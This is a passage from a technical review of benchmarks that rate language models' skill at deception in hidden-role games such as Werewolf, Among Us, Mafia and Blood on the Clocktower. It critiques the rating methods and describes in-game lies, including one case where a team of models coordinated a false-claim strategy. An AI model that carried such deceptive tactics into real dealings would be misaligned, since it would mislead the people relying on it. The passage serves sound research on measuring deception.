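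Every model that is strong at both skills would land above the line in this way, and every model that is weak at both would land below it. We should therefore expect the pattern in the chart even if reinforcement learning improved detection just as much as deception. The same problem affects the flat trend in detection over time. Dilution shrinks differences in detection to 40% of the size of differences in deception, while the larger number of crewmate games shrinks the random error to only about 63% of the error in deception ratings, so a real improvement in detection would be harder to see.

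Because crewmates can also win by completing tasks, a model that does so quickly gains Detection Elo without detecting an impostor. Impostors may likewise win without deceiving anyone. Mirakhor (2026) built AmongUs-X, a benchmark with 21 model families and more than 8,700 games, to test whether models in Among Us deceive or win by other means. Players state their beliefs at fixed points in each meeting.

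Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also ran 400 games between two models, Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Phi-4. Each model played a whole side, so dilution isn't an issue. Llama did better as impostor and Phi-4 as crewmate, which is evidence that being better in one role doesn't guarantee being better in the other. The result provides little evidence about reinforcement learning, since neither is a reasoning model, and a single pair can't establish that larger models tend to be relatively better at deception.

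The team published summaries of all 2,054 games, so someone could test the claim properly. The test would multiply each model's distance from the average by its team size (two for impostors, five for crewmates), then compare the reasoning models' leads in the two skills, with a bootstrap interval for the difference. Without that test, the study is good evidence that the reasoning models of early 2025 were better impostors, but much weaker evidence that their ability to detect lies had fallen behind.

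### Foaster's role ratings

Foaster's Werewolf tournament avoids the dilution because all the players on a side use the same model. Each day has three rounds of discussion. In each round, players choose to attack, defend, analyze or pass, and those defending themselves speak first.

Foaster gives each model one Elo rating as a werewolf and another as a villager. The last two columns show how far each rating is from the average for that role.

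| Model | Werewolf Elo | Villager Elo | Werewolf, against average | Villager, against average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1508 | 1476 | +357 | +227 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1163 | 1360 | +12 | +111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1103 | 1273 | −48 | +24 |
| Qwen3 | 1077 | 1274 | −74 | +25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 1107 | 1239 | −44 | −10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 1168 | 1091 | +17 | −158 |
| GPT-OSS | 931 | 1030 | −220 | −219 |

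The average rating is 1151 for werewolves and 1249 for villagers. All 14 ratings average exactly 1200, as they would if every rating started at 1200 and each game moved points from one side to the other. In that case, the 98-point gap is the villagers' advantage, and an average village beats average werewolves about 64% of the time.

Subtracting the average rating for each role changes how some models' two ratings compare. GPT-5's ratings are nearly equal, but it is much further above average when playing werewolves than when playing villagers. GPT-OSS is rated 99 points lower as werewolves than as villagers, but it is equally far below average in both roles.

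Foaster's overall rating averages a model's werewolf and villager ratings, which gives 1261 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 1130 for Kimi-K2. The two models are level as werewolves, so Gemini's whole lead comes from its play as a villager. Ranking deceivers by overall rating would therefore put Gemini second and hide its tie with Kimi-K2.

GPT-5's rating understates its record. The published ratings predict that it would win about 52 of its 60 games, but it won 58. A Bradley–Terry fit that also gives each model two ratings would predict exactly 58 wins. The Elo prediction is probably low because 60 games were too few to move GPT-5's rating as far from the starting value as its results justify.

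Foaster also publishes a grid with a row for each village and a column for each werewolf team, and argues that it reveals things a single Elo misses. For example, Kimi-K2's werewolves did well against the villages of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini but worse against those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Foaster calls a "spiky" style. However, the role ratings already predict this pattern, giving Kimi-K2's werewolves a 35–40% chance against the first two villages, 25% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15% against GPT-5. Five games per cell are too few to show a match-up effect beyond those predictions. Foaster sensibly advises readers to look at whole rows and columns.

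The Spyfall tournament of Wibowo and colleagues has 600 games for each pair of models, enough for a better test. Qwen 3 30B has a rating of 1016 and Gemma 3 12B has 1003, so Qwen should win about 52% of their games. It won slightly under 47%. Qwen ranks higher because it did better than Gemma against the two Gemini models. The shortfall is a little more than chance would usually produce in one pair, but the chance of a gap this large in at least one of the 15 pairs is roughly one in five. If the effect is real, the order of the two models depends on which other models are in the tournament, and Gemma might rank above Qwen without the Gemini models.

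### Reading the margins on Clocktower Radio

Each match is a pair of mirrored games, as Clocktower Radio's *How It Works* explains. The site's rating is a Bradley–Terry fit with a 95% margin of error, and 1500 is average. These are some of the leading models on 1 May 2026 and on Clocktower Radio's board twelve days later:

| Model | Rating, 1 May | Matches, 1 May | Rating, 13 May |
|---|---|---|---|
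| Kimi K2.6 | 1747 ± 105 | 34 | 1712 ± 73 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1743 ± 101 | 26 | 1737 ± 72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1700 ± 78 | 40 | 1691 ± 62 |
| GPT-5.2 (Medium) | 1698 ± 61 | 82 | 1699 ± 57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1678 ± 91 | 37 | 1697 ± 70 |
| GLM 5.1 | 1678 ± 71 | 45 | 1666 ± 66 |
| GPT-5.2 (Low) | 1614 ± 58 | 64 | 1630 ± 61 |

On 1 May, Kimi K2.6 led MiMo-V2.5-Pro by 4 points. The margin of error on the difference between two ratings is roughly the square root of the sum of their squared margins, here √(105² + 101²), or 146 points. Kimi could have been anywhere from 142 points worse than MiMo to 150 points better, so the data didn't support ranking either model above the other.

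By 13 May the two had changed places, and MiMo led by 25 points. The margin of error was about 103 points, so this order was no better supported than the earlier one. MiMo's lead over each of the next seven models was within the margin of error. The ninth model, GPT-5.2 at its low setting, was 107 points behind with a margin of 94, but even that gap would not be statistically significant after correcting for comparing the leader with 26 other models.

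For roughly even games, the margin of error on one rating is about 681/√n points, where n is the number of games. A margin of 50 points takes about 190 games, and 20 points takes about 1,160. Wibowo and colleagues had margins of 11 to 13 points with 3,000 games per model. MiMo and Kimi would each have to play about 1,500 games to reduce the margin on the difference between their ratings to 25 points.

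The two leaders on 1 May may have ranked so high partly because they had played so few matches. University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes research which found that Bradley–Terry rankings can make a newer model look stronger than it is when models have played uneven numbers of games. Luck is a likely cause, because ratings from few games vary more and so appear disproportionately often at the top and bottom of the table. Kimi's rating fell by 35 points as its margin shrank. The same research found that Glicko, a relative of Elo, gave the most consistent rankings. Glicko stores an uncertainty with each rating, changes uncertain ratings faster and gives less weight to results against opponents whose strength is uncertain.

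The good side wins 60% of all games. Mirroring keeps this advantage from biasing the site's ratings, but a single rating still obscures large differences between roles. DeepSeek V3.2 was 273 points below average on 1 May. In 30 matches, it had won 13% of its games as good and 37% as evil. Its opponents were fairly weak, with an average rating of about 1420, and an average model would win about 70% of games against them as good and 52% as evil. If each role had its own rating, DeepSeek would be about 475 points below average as good but only about 110 below as evil, so its low overall rating comes mostly from its poor play as good. With 30 games as evil, its true win rate in that role could be anywhere from 22% to 54%. This range includes the average model's 52%, so DeepSeek might be an average deceiver.

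A Bradley–Terry fit to a whole history also treats old and new games alike. The site changed the length of the discussions in March 2026 and first used the same random seed for both mirrored games on 17 April. If the fit still includes earlier matches, the ratings combine results from slightly different games. A team that changes its rules partway should fit the two periods separately and check whether the ratings agree.

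### Rating a team from its members

When several models share a side, a rating system needs a rule for combining their strengths. TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to match players on Xbox, represents each player's skill by a mean μ and an uncertainty σ. It assumes that a player's performance is their skill plus random noise, that a team's performance is the sum of its members' performances, and that the team with the higher total wins. After each game, it updates every player's μ and σ.

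Unlike Deception Elo, TrueSkill takes the partner into account. A werewolf whose partner has a high μ is more likely to win, so it gains less from winning. μ also changes more for players with a larger σ. If a newcomer with σ = 8.3 and an established model with σ = 2 win together, the newcomer's μ rises about 17 times as much.

TrueSkill adds up the ratings of a team's members, which skews its predictions in hidden-role games, where the sides are unequal by design. Every player starts at μ = 25, so six villagers total 150 and two werewolves 50, and the system would predict an almost certain win for the village before anyone had played. Anyone using TrueSkill for Werewolf has to average the members' ratings instead, or correct for each role. LMArena, now called Arena, has extended both Bradley–Terry and Elo to players made up of several parts, each of which contributes to the player's strength.

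Games without teams avoid this difficulty. *Elimination Game Benchmark*, by the developer lechmazur, ranks models by TrueSkill in a Survivor-style game where each player is on its own. Murphy rates the players in Agent Island with a Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to games with more than two players. A player's chance of finishing first is its strength divided by the total strength of all the players, and the same rule then applies to second place among those who remain. GPT-5.5 leads with a mean skill of 5.64, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 3.10. These numbers are on a different scale from Elo ratings, so they are not comparable with Foaster or Clocktower scores.

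All the team methods assume that each member adds a fixed amount of strength, regardless of its teammates. Hidden-role games often break this assumption, because what one player says changes how suspicious the others look. In one of Foaster's games, the two GPT-OSS werewolves defended themselves in almost the same words. A villager pointed out that they had "read the same script", and the village eliminated both. Either defense might have been believed on its own, so the same werewolf could have been safer with a partner that wrote differently. A rating that only adds up individual strengths cannot represent this effect.

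## Separating a model's skill from its role and its team-mates

When several models share a side, they all get the same result, including any that contributed nothing. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes a game of Blood on the Clocktower in which copies of GPT-6 Astra played the evil side against copies of Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon, the leading evil player, pretended to have a power that helps the good side find evil players. An evil team-mate privately suggested that the Demon accuse it. The good players executed the team-mate, learned that it had been evil, and trusted the Demon for the rest of the game, which evil won. The team-mate would score badly on votes received or rounds survived, even though it came up with the winning plan. If the two players had run on different models, a win rate would have given both models equal credit.

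A deceiver can also win because the other side plays badly. In Mini-Mafia, Costa and Vicente's four-player game, a mafioso and a detective compete for the vote of one surviving villager. GPT-4.1 Mini played both mafioso and villager in two sets of 100 games. The mafia won 21 games when Grok 3 Mini was the detective and 81 when Llama 3.1 8B was. The mafioso's win rate alone is therefore a weak measure of how well its model deceives.

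To separate a model's skill from its role and its team-mates, Costa and Vicente use a formula with a separate term for each player. Game Arena compares models role by role and relies on random seating to average out differences between team-mates.

### The Mini-Mafia formula

If p is the probability that the mafia wins, the formula is

logit(p) = v × (m − d)

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). It is 0 when p is 50%, positive above that and negative below. The other letters each describe one player's model:

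- **m**, deception, is how convincing the model is as the mafioso.
- **d**, disclosure, is how well it gets the truth across as the detective.
- **v**, detection, is how strongly its vote as the villager responds to the difference between the other two.

The formula follows from three assumptions. First, the result depends on m and d only through their difference x = m − d, so logit(p) is some function f(v, x). Second, a villager facing an equally matched mafioso and detective votes at random, so f(v, 0) = 0 for every v. Third, a villager with no sensitivity also votes at random, so f(0, x) = 0 for every x.

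When v and x are small, any smooth function is close to a sum of this kind:

f(v, x) ≈ a + bv + cx + ev² + gvx + hx²

Setting x to 0 leaves a + bv + ev², which is 0 for every v only if a, b and e are all 0. Setting v to 0 then leaves cx + hx², so c and h are 0 too. Only gvx remains, and choosing the units of v so that g = 1 gives the formula.

For example, if a mafioso has m = 0 and the other two players have d = 1 and v = 1, the logit is 1 × (0 − 1) = −1, and the mafia's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e¹), or 27%. If d is −1 instead, the logit is +1 and the chance is 73%.

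| | Strong detective (d = 1) | Weak detective (d = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Average villager (v = 1) | 27% | 73% |
| Sensitive villager (v = 2) | 12% | 88% |

The mafioso is equally skilled in all four cases. The second row also shows that "detection" is a slightly misleading name for v. A sensitive villager follows the better argument, which helps the town when the detective argues better and hurts it when the mafioso does. Grok 3 Mini was the best villager in the study, but with Llama 3.1 8B as detective and another Grok as mafioso, its town won only 28 of 100 games, compared with about 50 if the villager had tossed a coin.

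As with Elo ratings, only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every m and every d changes no prediction. A deception score of 0.5 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another model's m or a detective's d. Doubling every m and d while halving every v also changes no prediction. Costa and Vicente fix the zero point and the scale by setting the average m to 0 and the average v to 1. Adding a model to the study can therefore shift the other models' scores, even if they play exactly as before.

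### Ten models in 140 line-ups

Ten models can fill three roles in 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 ways. Costa and Vicente tested 140 of these line-ups in 100 games each, 14,000 in total. Five of the models served as fixed backgrounds, each playing two of the roles while all ten models took turns in the third. Costa and Vicente then estimated the 30 scores (an m, a d and a v for each model) from all the games together, starting from a mild assumption that no score is far from zero.

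Every model faced the same five backgrounds in each role, so their plain win rates are comparable too. These are worked out from the published counts, with 500 games behind each figure:

| Model | As mafioso | As detective | As villager |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 39.8% | 70.8% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37.2% | 72.0% | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35.6% | 70.8% | 54.4% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 35.4% | 72.8% | 83.6% |
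| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 32.6% | 63.4% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 28.4% | 74.0% | 57.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.6% | 50.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 25.2% | 67.8% | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.0% | 50.2% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 22.6% | 56.0% |

Costa and Vicente emphasize three surprises in the fitted scores. Grok 3 Mini, a small and cheap model, is the best detector. GPT-5 Mini, also small, is the best discloser. Claude Sonnet 4 is the worst detector, behind two models small enough to run locally.

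Grok's win rate as villager is 12 points higher than the next model's, a solid lead given that the margin of error on the difference is about 5 points. The other two rankings are less certain. GPT-5 Mini leads Grok as detective by only 1.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. The published tables also give different counts of town wins for the games in which GPT-5 Mini played all three roles, 72 in one place and 65 in two others. If 65 is correct, Grok is slightly ahead as detective. Claude Sonnet 4 is only 1.2 points below Mistral as villager, so it may not be the worst. It is still surprising that Claude, a much larger model, did no better than Mistral and Llama.

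The transcripts help to explain the detective scores. As the detective, GPT-5 Mini announced what it knew in the first round of discussion in 99.8% of its games. Llama never revealed its role in 69.9% of its games, so a mafioso facing it often had no accusation to answer. The mafiosi, by contrast, nearly all defended themselves by accusing the detective in return, and differed mainly in how well they did it.

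### How well the formula predicts

To test the formula, Costa and Vicente repeatedly set aside 28 of the 140 line-ups, estimated the scores from the other 112, and predicted the mafia's win rate in the 28. They measured the error with a Brier score, here the average squared difference between the predicted and observed win rates. They report 0.0073 for the formula and 0.0312 for always guessing one half, so the formula's error was 76.6% smaller.

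That baseline seems to be mislabelled. On the published counts, always guessing one half gives an error of about 0.052, while always guessing the mafia's overall win rate of 35.4% gives an error of about 0.031. The formula therefore cuts the error by 76.6% compared with guessing the overall win rate, which is the harder baseline to beat, and by about 86% compared with guessing one half.

A Brier score of 0.0073 corresponds to a typical error of 8.5 percentage points. Some of this error comes from luck in the observed results, since even perfect predictions would score about 0.002 with 100 games per line-up. Without that luck, the formula's typical error is about 7 points. The formula is accurate enough to tell a strong line-up from a weak one but not to separate two similar models.

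Neither baseline tests whether v should multiply the gap. A simpler formula might add the three skills, so that a better villager always helped the town by the same amount on the logit scale. The published counts are strong evidence against this formula. When Grok replaced Mistral as both mafioso and villager, the town's wins rose from 59 to 95 with GPT-5 Mini as detective, but only from 26 to 28 with Llama. If the skills were added, the logit would have risen by the same amount both times, but it rose by 2.6 with GPT-5 Mini and 0.1 with Llama. Multiplication captures how much more a responsive villager helps when the detective gives it something to respond to.

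The predictions are worst where the formula gives the mafia a high chance of winning. Costa and Vicente attribute this to the derivation, which assumes that v × (m − d) is small. This may be right, but the value is even further from zero in some line-ups with Grok, where the mafia won only one or two games in 100. Errors there are harder to see because changes in the value barely affect a win rate that is already near zero. Another possible cause is the detective's silence. The mafia won more than 60% of games in only six line-ups, five of them with Llama as detective, and the formula may not apply to games without an accusation.

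The biggest gap in the evidence is that at least two roles always ran on the same model. Of the 1,000 possible line-ups, 720 have three different models, and the study tested none of them. Costa and Vicente acknowledge that their test doesn't confirm the formula for these line-ups. If a villager tends to trust a detective whose writing resembles its own, the scores would partly reflect that. A few hundred games with three different models would be an inexpensive check. The paper's complementary analysis, which ranks the models by their results in each background, gives a similar order, but it can't serve as that check because it uses the same games.

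### Game Arena's method, step by step

Game Arena has eight players and four roles, so a formula like Mini-Mafia's would need many more terms. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues instead use a method from Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Three of that paper's authors also worked on Game Arena. The method starts with the recorded games and treats the evaluation itself as a game on paper:

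1. For every model and role, calculate the role win rate, written here as w(model, role).
2. Set up an imaginary contest with three players. Player A chooses a model, player B chooses a model, and a role-picker chooses a role. A scores w(A's model, role) − w(B's model, role), and B scores the opposite. The role-picker scores the size of the gap, so it does best by choosing roles that separate the two models.
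3. Find an equilibrium of this contest, meaning a pattern of choices that no player can improve on alone.
4. Rate each model by how well it does, on average, against the opponents and roles in that equilibrium.
5. Bootstrap the games 1,000 times to get a 95% confidence interval for each rating.

The equilibrium in step 3 is a correlated equilibrium. It can be pictured as a lottery that draws a role and two models together, after which each player learns only its own part of the draw. The lottery is an equilibrium if no player could expect to gain by swapping its part for another. Many lotteries usually meet this condition, so the researchers use the one with maximum entropy, which spreads the probability as widely as the condition allows.

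In the more familiar Nash equilibrium, players choose independently. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues avoided it because it might settle on the single role that separates the models most, and luck in that role's results would then influence the ranking too much.

Liu and colleagues define a model's rating as its regret, which is what player A would gain by always choosing that model instead of following the lottery. No player can gain by departing from an equilibrium, so no rating should exceed zero by more than the calculation's small tolerance. The best model is therefore always rated close to zero, and the others below it.

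### Two models and two roles

Suppose model X wins 60% of its games as a werewolf and 50% as a villager, while model Y wins 40% and 60%. X is 20 points better as a werewolf and Y is 10 points better as a villager. The maximum-entropy lottery for this case is:

| Role drawn | X against X | X against Y | Y against Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 19% | 22% | 6% |
| Villager | 19% | 0% | 34% |

The zero keeps the role-picker from gaining by switching roles. If the lottery ever matched X against Y as villagers, a role-picker told to pick villager could expect to do better by picking werewolf, where the gap is 20 points instead of 10.

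The other constraint applies to a player told to choose Y, who is a villager twice as often as a werewolf (34% against 17%, counting half of the mixed games). Switching to X would gain the player 20 points when they are a werewolf and lose them 10 when they are a villager. On average these cancel exactly, so the player has no reason to switch.

X's rating is its average gain against opponents drawn from the lottery. X plays werewolf against Y 17% of the time and gains 20 points, and plays villager against Y 34% of the time and loses 10. These contributions are +3.4 and −3.4, so X's rating is 0. Y gets −6.0 from the werewolf role and +1.9 from the villager role, for a rating of −4.1. Game Arena's leaderboard splits each model's rating into role contributions in the same way. The werewolf contribution is more useful for studying deception than the overall rating, because a model like X can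 have an overall rating of zero and still be a much better werewolf than its opponent.

### The ratings

The table shows equilibrium ratings and Elo ratings from the same 31,472 games, with 95% intervals in brackets. For the Elo ratings, the researchers counted a win for one model over another whenever the first model's side won and the second's lost, and set the lowest model's rating to zero.

| Model | Equilibrium rating | Elo |
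|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.10% (−0.01 to 0.21) | 151 (144 to 160) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36% (−0.67 to −0.05) | 124 (116 to 132) |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% (−1.72 to −0.52) | 122 (115 to 130) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% (−1.98 to −0.64) | 110 (103 to 119) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% (−4.33 to −3.01) | 96 (89 to 105) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23% (−6.05 to −4.41) | 50 (43 to 59) |
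| Grok 4 | −5.28% (−6.17 to −4.39) | 39 (33 to 48) |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% (−7.93 to −5.63) | 0 |

The two Gemini models contributed positively on both the werewolf and village sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning contributed negatively as the Seer, which the researchers interpret as a sign that they struggled to share what they knew without attracting suspicion. GPT-5 mini's contribution was negative in every role.

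Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also compared their method with a group version of Elo and with OpenSkill, a free rating system similar to TrueSkill. All three gave similar rankings, but they report that the equilibrium ratings had narrower intervals and separated the top models better.

This advantage is smaller than it sounds. The method holds the leader's score close to zero, so the leader's interval is necessarily narrow. Gemini 3 Pro's is 0.22 points wide, while GPT-5 mini's is 2.3. The Elo ratings in the table also separate the top two models at least as clearly. Gemini 3 Pro leads by 27 Elo points, with a margin of error of about 8 on each rating, while the gap between the two equilibrium intervals is very small. A better argument for the equilibrium method is that it shows which roles a model is good at, though separate ratings for each role can show that too.

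### The spread of one game and the uncertainty of a win rate

Before solving for the equilibrium, the researchers adjust the win rates for uncertainty. They treat each win rate as a bell curve and replace the gap between two models' win rates with the probability that a random draw from one curve is higher than a draw from the other. This probability moves towards one half when the curves are wide, so noisy roles should count for less.

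The paper gives the width of each curve as √(w(1 − w)), which is the standard deviation of a single game's result. The uncertainty of a win rate w measured over n games is instead the standard error, √(w(1 − w)/n).

If roles were evenly shared, each model was the Seer in about 3,900 games. Suppose two models won 60% and 55% of theirs.

| | Single-game spread | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Width of each curve | about 49 points | about 0.8 points |
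| Probability that the first model's draw is higher | 53% | over 99.99% |

With the single-game spread, the probability stays at 53% whether the models played 40 games or 40,000. The adjustment therefore can't give less weight to roles with unreliable results, which is its stated purpose. A Seer win rate from a few games would count as much as one from thousands.

This step probably has little effect on the published ranking. The single-game spread is about 50 points for any win rate near 50%, so all the gaps shrink by about the same factor. Dividing the spread by √n might make the ratings worse. With thousands of games, almost every probability would be close to 0 or 1, and a reliable lead of 4 points would count as much as a lead of 20. The confidence intervals come from resampling the games, so they don't depend on this step to measure uncertainty. The paper may also describe the calculation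 inaccurately, which anyone can check in the published code.

### What happens when one team member changes

Game Arena's role win rates still count whole-side wins, so they depend partly on a model's team-mates. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues looked at team-mates directly with what they call a substitution index. It treats the players in one role as a team: the two werewolves, the four ordinary villagers, the Seer alone and the Doctor alone. V(C) is the share of games that a team C won. To compare models a and b, the index takes every team that includes a, replaces one copy of a with b, and averages the difference:

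S(a, b) = average of [V(C) − V(C with b in place of a)]

Suppose model a wins 40% of games as a werewolf with partner P and 36% with partner Q, while model b wins 46% with P and 40% with Q. Replacing model a with model b raises the win rate by 6 points in one team and 4 in the other, an average of 5. The printed formula gives −5 because it subtracts the new team's rate from the old one's. But according to the paper's explanation, a positive value means the replacement helps, so either the formula or the explanation has the wrong sign. Readers can interpret the published charts using their color key, in which a green column marks a model that improves the teams it joins.

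By this measure, Gemini 3 Pro Preview improved the team in every role, whichever model it replaced. Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 improved the team except when they replaced Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 mini and the two Grok models were generally weak team-mates, and the results for the two Claude models depended more on the role.

For the Seer and the Doctor, the index adds nothing to the role win rates, because each is a team of one and the index is just the difference between two models' win rates in that role. It can add information about werewolf pairs, where random seating would give each pair of different models about 980 games. It is much noisier for villagers. Eight models can form 330 different teams of four, counting teams with repeated models, which leaves an average of 95 games per team. A team of four copies of one model would play only about eight games. The index weights all teams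 equally, so a lucky run of eight games can count as much as the results of 180.

The team's earlier attempt to rank pairs of models was inconclusive, more likely because two models fill only a small part of an eight-player table than because data was missing. Many of the "cooperating" pairs were also just two villagers who happened to be on the winning side. Missing data, which the team suggested as a possible reason, is unlikely to be the main one. Although 48% of the comparisons were missing, most of those were impossible by definition because the two pairs shared a model. Only 8% of the possible comparisons were missing.

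A regression would use the data better. It could model the logit of a werewolf win in each game as a constant, plus a strength for each werewolf, minus a strength for each of the six village players. Eight models in four roles give 32 strengths to estimate, using all 31,472 games. Basketball analysts use a similar method to rate players whose team-mates change during a game. The estimates would show how much each model adds when all the other players stay the same. Extra terms for particular werewolf pairs could test whether some models work unusually well or badly together.

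### Objections to the Game Arena ranking

A model's rating depends on which other models are in the tournament. Suppose model Z joins X and Y from the example and wins 65% in both roles. Z is better than X and Y in each role, so both players always choose it, and the maximum-entropy lottery makes the two roles equally likely. X's rating drops from 0 to −10 and Y's from −4.1 to −15, although neither has played another game. The gap between them also changes, from 4.1 to 5. Ratings from different dates therefore can't be compared, and the leader's rating can't show progress because it is always near zero.

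Liu and colleagues' partial answer is that adding exact duplicates need not change the ratings. They tested this by ranking 17 language models on 500 written prompts, then adding copies of prompts that the top model did badly on. Its Elo rank fell once they had added 250 copies, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even with 500. That same model was also the judge, so the test is better evidence about the method than about the models. The protection depends on a special measure of entropy that recognizes duplicates. With ordinary entropy, the rankings changed. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe their equilibrium only as "maximum entropy", so it is unclear whether Game Arena has this protection. Even if it does, the protection would not apply to a new model that plays differently from the rest.

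There is also a conflict of interest. Google owns Kaggle, most of the Game Arena team work at Google, and Google's models took the first two places. Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, highlighted those two places when announcing the Werewolf results. The team balanced the rules using only games that Gemini 3 Pro Preview played against itself, so the rules may unintentionally suit that model.

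In the team's defense, Elo and two methods borrowed from voting theory put the eight models in the same order, so Gemini's first place doesn't depend on which of these formulas is used. But all three methods use the same games, so any advantage that came from the rules or the prompts would affect all three rankings. The public data and code are more useful for checking this, since outside researchers could run new games with different prompts and see whether the order holds. Gemini 3 Pro also finished eighth in the same platform's poker tournament, which is some evidence that the team wasn't favoring its own models in every game.

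Newer models have since overtaken the eight in the table. Doroshenko (2026) reported in *AI Benchmark Digest* on 2 April that GPT-5.4 had taken first place on the Werewolf leaderboard with a rating of 0.08%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at −0.38%. The digest gives no confidence intervals. The change of leader is further evidence that the method doesn't guarantee a Google model first place.

Patel's tournament, published in November 2026, covers more recent models. In each of its 386 games, copies of one model played the good side and copies of another played the evil side, so different models never shared the credit for a win. GPT-6 Astra ranked first, about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, which was released seven months earlier. That gap implies Astra would win about 92% of games between them.

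## Checking that wins come from talk and deceit

A deceiver rating measures how often a model wins as the deceiver. It measures deceit only if deceit produced the wins, and a deceiver can also win in several other ways.

### Other ways to win, and how to test for them

| How else the deceiver could have won | Test |
|---|---|
| Better movement, timing or choice of victim | Replay the same deals without discussion, or have one model choose the deceiver's actions and another write its messages |
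| Opponents who detect badly | Run the same deceiver against several majority models, at least one of them a proven detector |
| Opponents who break the format | Calculate the win rate with and without the games in which an opponent's invalid answer cost its side a vote or the game |
| Knowledge of the game from training data | Change the names, the theme, the word lists and one rule, and see whether the ranking holds |

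Splitting a player between two models is the most direct test of the first explanation. In this invented example, the figures are win rates as impostor:

| | A writes the messages | B writes the messages |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses the actions | 60% | 57% |
| B chooses the actions | 43% | 40% |

When each model plays normally, A's win rate is 20 points higher than B's. A split player uses one model to choose actions and another to write messages. Changing the model that acts moves the win rate by 17 points and changing the model that writes moves it by 3, so most of A's advantage comes from killing and hiding. The split player may be weaker than either model alone, because its two models have to share a memory and the writer will sometimes have to explain a move it wouldn't have made.

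To check whether a deceiver wins because its opponents are easy to fool, a team needs to know how well those opponents detect deception. Mini-Mafia's detection scores measure this. If a deceiver's lead disappears against the best villagers, the lead probably came from playing weaker ones.

Format errors can also make a model look worse at deception than it is. Bauer (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, found that some reasoning models leaked their private reasoning into the public chat, sometimes because the program had cut the reasoning off before its end marker. If a model playing a secret fascist reveals its plan because its reasoning hit a length limit, it has not necessarily failed at lying.

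Training data can affect how well a model plays Mafia, because people have played the game since 1986 and written a great deal about it. New material is easy to make. Karabag and colleagues wrote a prompt that gives a model the existing Chameleon categories and asks for new ones, each with 16 secret words. A model outside the tournament should write them, so that no competitor plays with words it chose itself. Adding a new rule is a harder test. For example, Mittal added a Jester to Werewolf, which makes the standard habit of joining the vote against whoever looks suspicious a losing move. Knowing Mafia well is a real ability, but a lead that exists only under the familiar rules is weak evidence of a general skill at deceiving.

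### Hoodwinked with and without discussion

O'Gara ran the no-discussion test in 2023. GPT-3.5 played 100 games of *Hoodwinked* against itself with a discussion before each vote and 100 without, and O'Gara repeated the experiment with GPT-3 Curie. O'Gara also counted how often innocent players who had seen the murder voted for the killer.

| | Without discussion | With discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Games in which GPT-3.5 players banished the killer | 32% | 43% |
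| Games in which Curie players banished the killer | 33% | 55% |
| GPT-3.5 witnesses' votes for the killer | 100% | 100% |
| Curie witnesses' votes for the killer | 82% | 70% |

The killer did worse when everyone could talk, but the killer's lies may still have worked. Discussion lets witnesses tell the others what they saw, which helps the innocents, but it also lets the killer deny it, which hurts them. The observed 22-point rise in Curie's banishment rate could mean that sharing information added 30 points and lying removed 8, or that sharing information added 22 and lying had no effect.

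Witnesses' votes separate the two effects because witnesses already know who the killer is. They can't learn the killer's identity from discussion, so if they vote less accurately afterward, something in the discussion misled them. Curie's witnesses voted 12 points less accurately after discussion, while players who had not seen the murder voted 22 points more accurately.

This comparison is clever, but its evidence is thin. O'Gara doesn't give the number of witness votes. Killers in the study averaged about 1.4 murders per game, and a fifth of the murders had a witness, so 100 games would include only about 28 witnessed murders. The 12-point drop would need about 95 witness votes in each condition to exceed its margin of error. Other innocents may have confused the witnesses by guessing wrongly, and the longer prompt may have distracted a model as weak as Curie. It would help to add a third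 condition in which everyone speaks but the program replaces the killer's statement with an empty remark about how frightening the situation is. Any difference between this condition and the full discussion would come from the killer's words.

GPT-3.5's witnesses never wavered. In the one comparison that isolates deceit, then, the better model showed no sign of being deceived.

O'Gara also argues that the more advanced killers, which won 18 of 24 comparisons, did so through talk and not better actions. They murdered in front of a witness about as often as the less advanced killers (20% of murders against 21%) and killed about as many players per game (1.40 against 1.38). Non-witnesses, who depend on the discussion, were less likely to vote for the more advanced killer in 19 of 24 comparisons. But the more advanced killers also waited longer before their first murder in 75% of comparisons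 and let more innocents escape in 79%. Their actions therefore differed about as consistently as the votes did, and waiting might itself make a killer harder to identify. Playing every pairing without discussion would have shown whether talk was responsible, but O'Gara reports such games only for GPT-3.5 and Curie, each playing itself.

### Actions and words in MineAmongUs

Ahn and colleagues built MineAmongUs, a Minecraft version of Among Us with six crewmates and two impostors. Two of the researchers read the logs of 48 games and defined 23 kinds of deceptive act, some physical and some verbal. A judge model, Qwen3.6-27B, then labelled these acts in 192 games, half played entirely by GPT-4.1-mini and half by Qwen3.6-27B itself. The last column below is the correlation between how often an act occurred in a game and whether the impostors won.

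| Act | Channel | Times recorded | Correlation with winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing a kill to avoid witnesses | Action | 618 | +0.434 |
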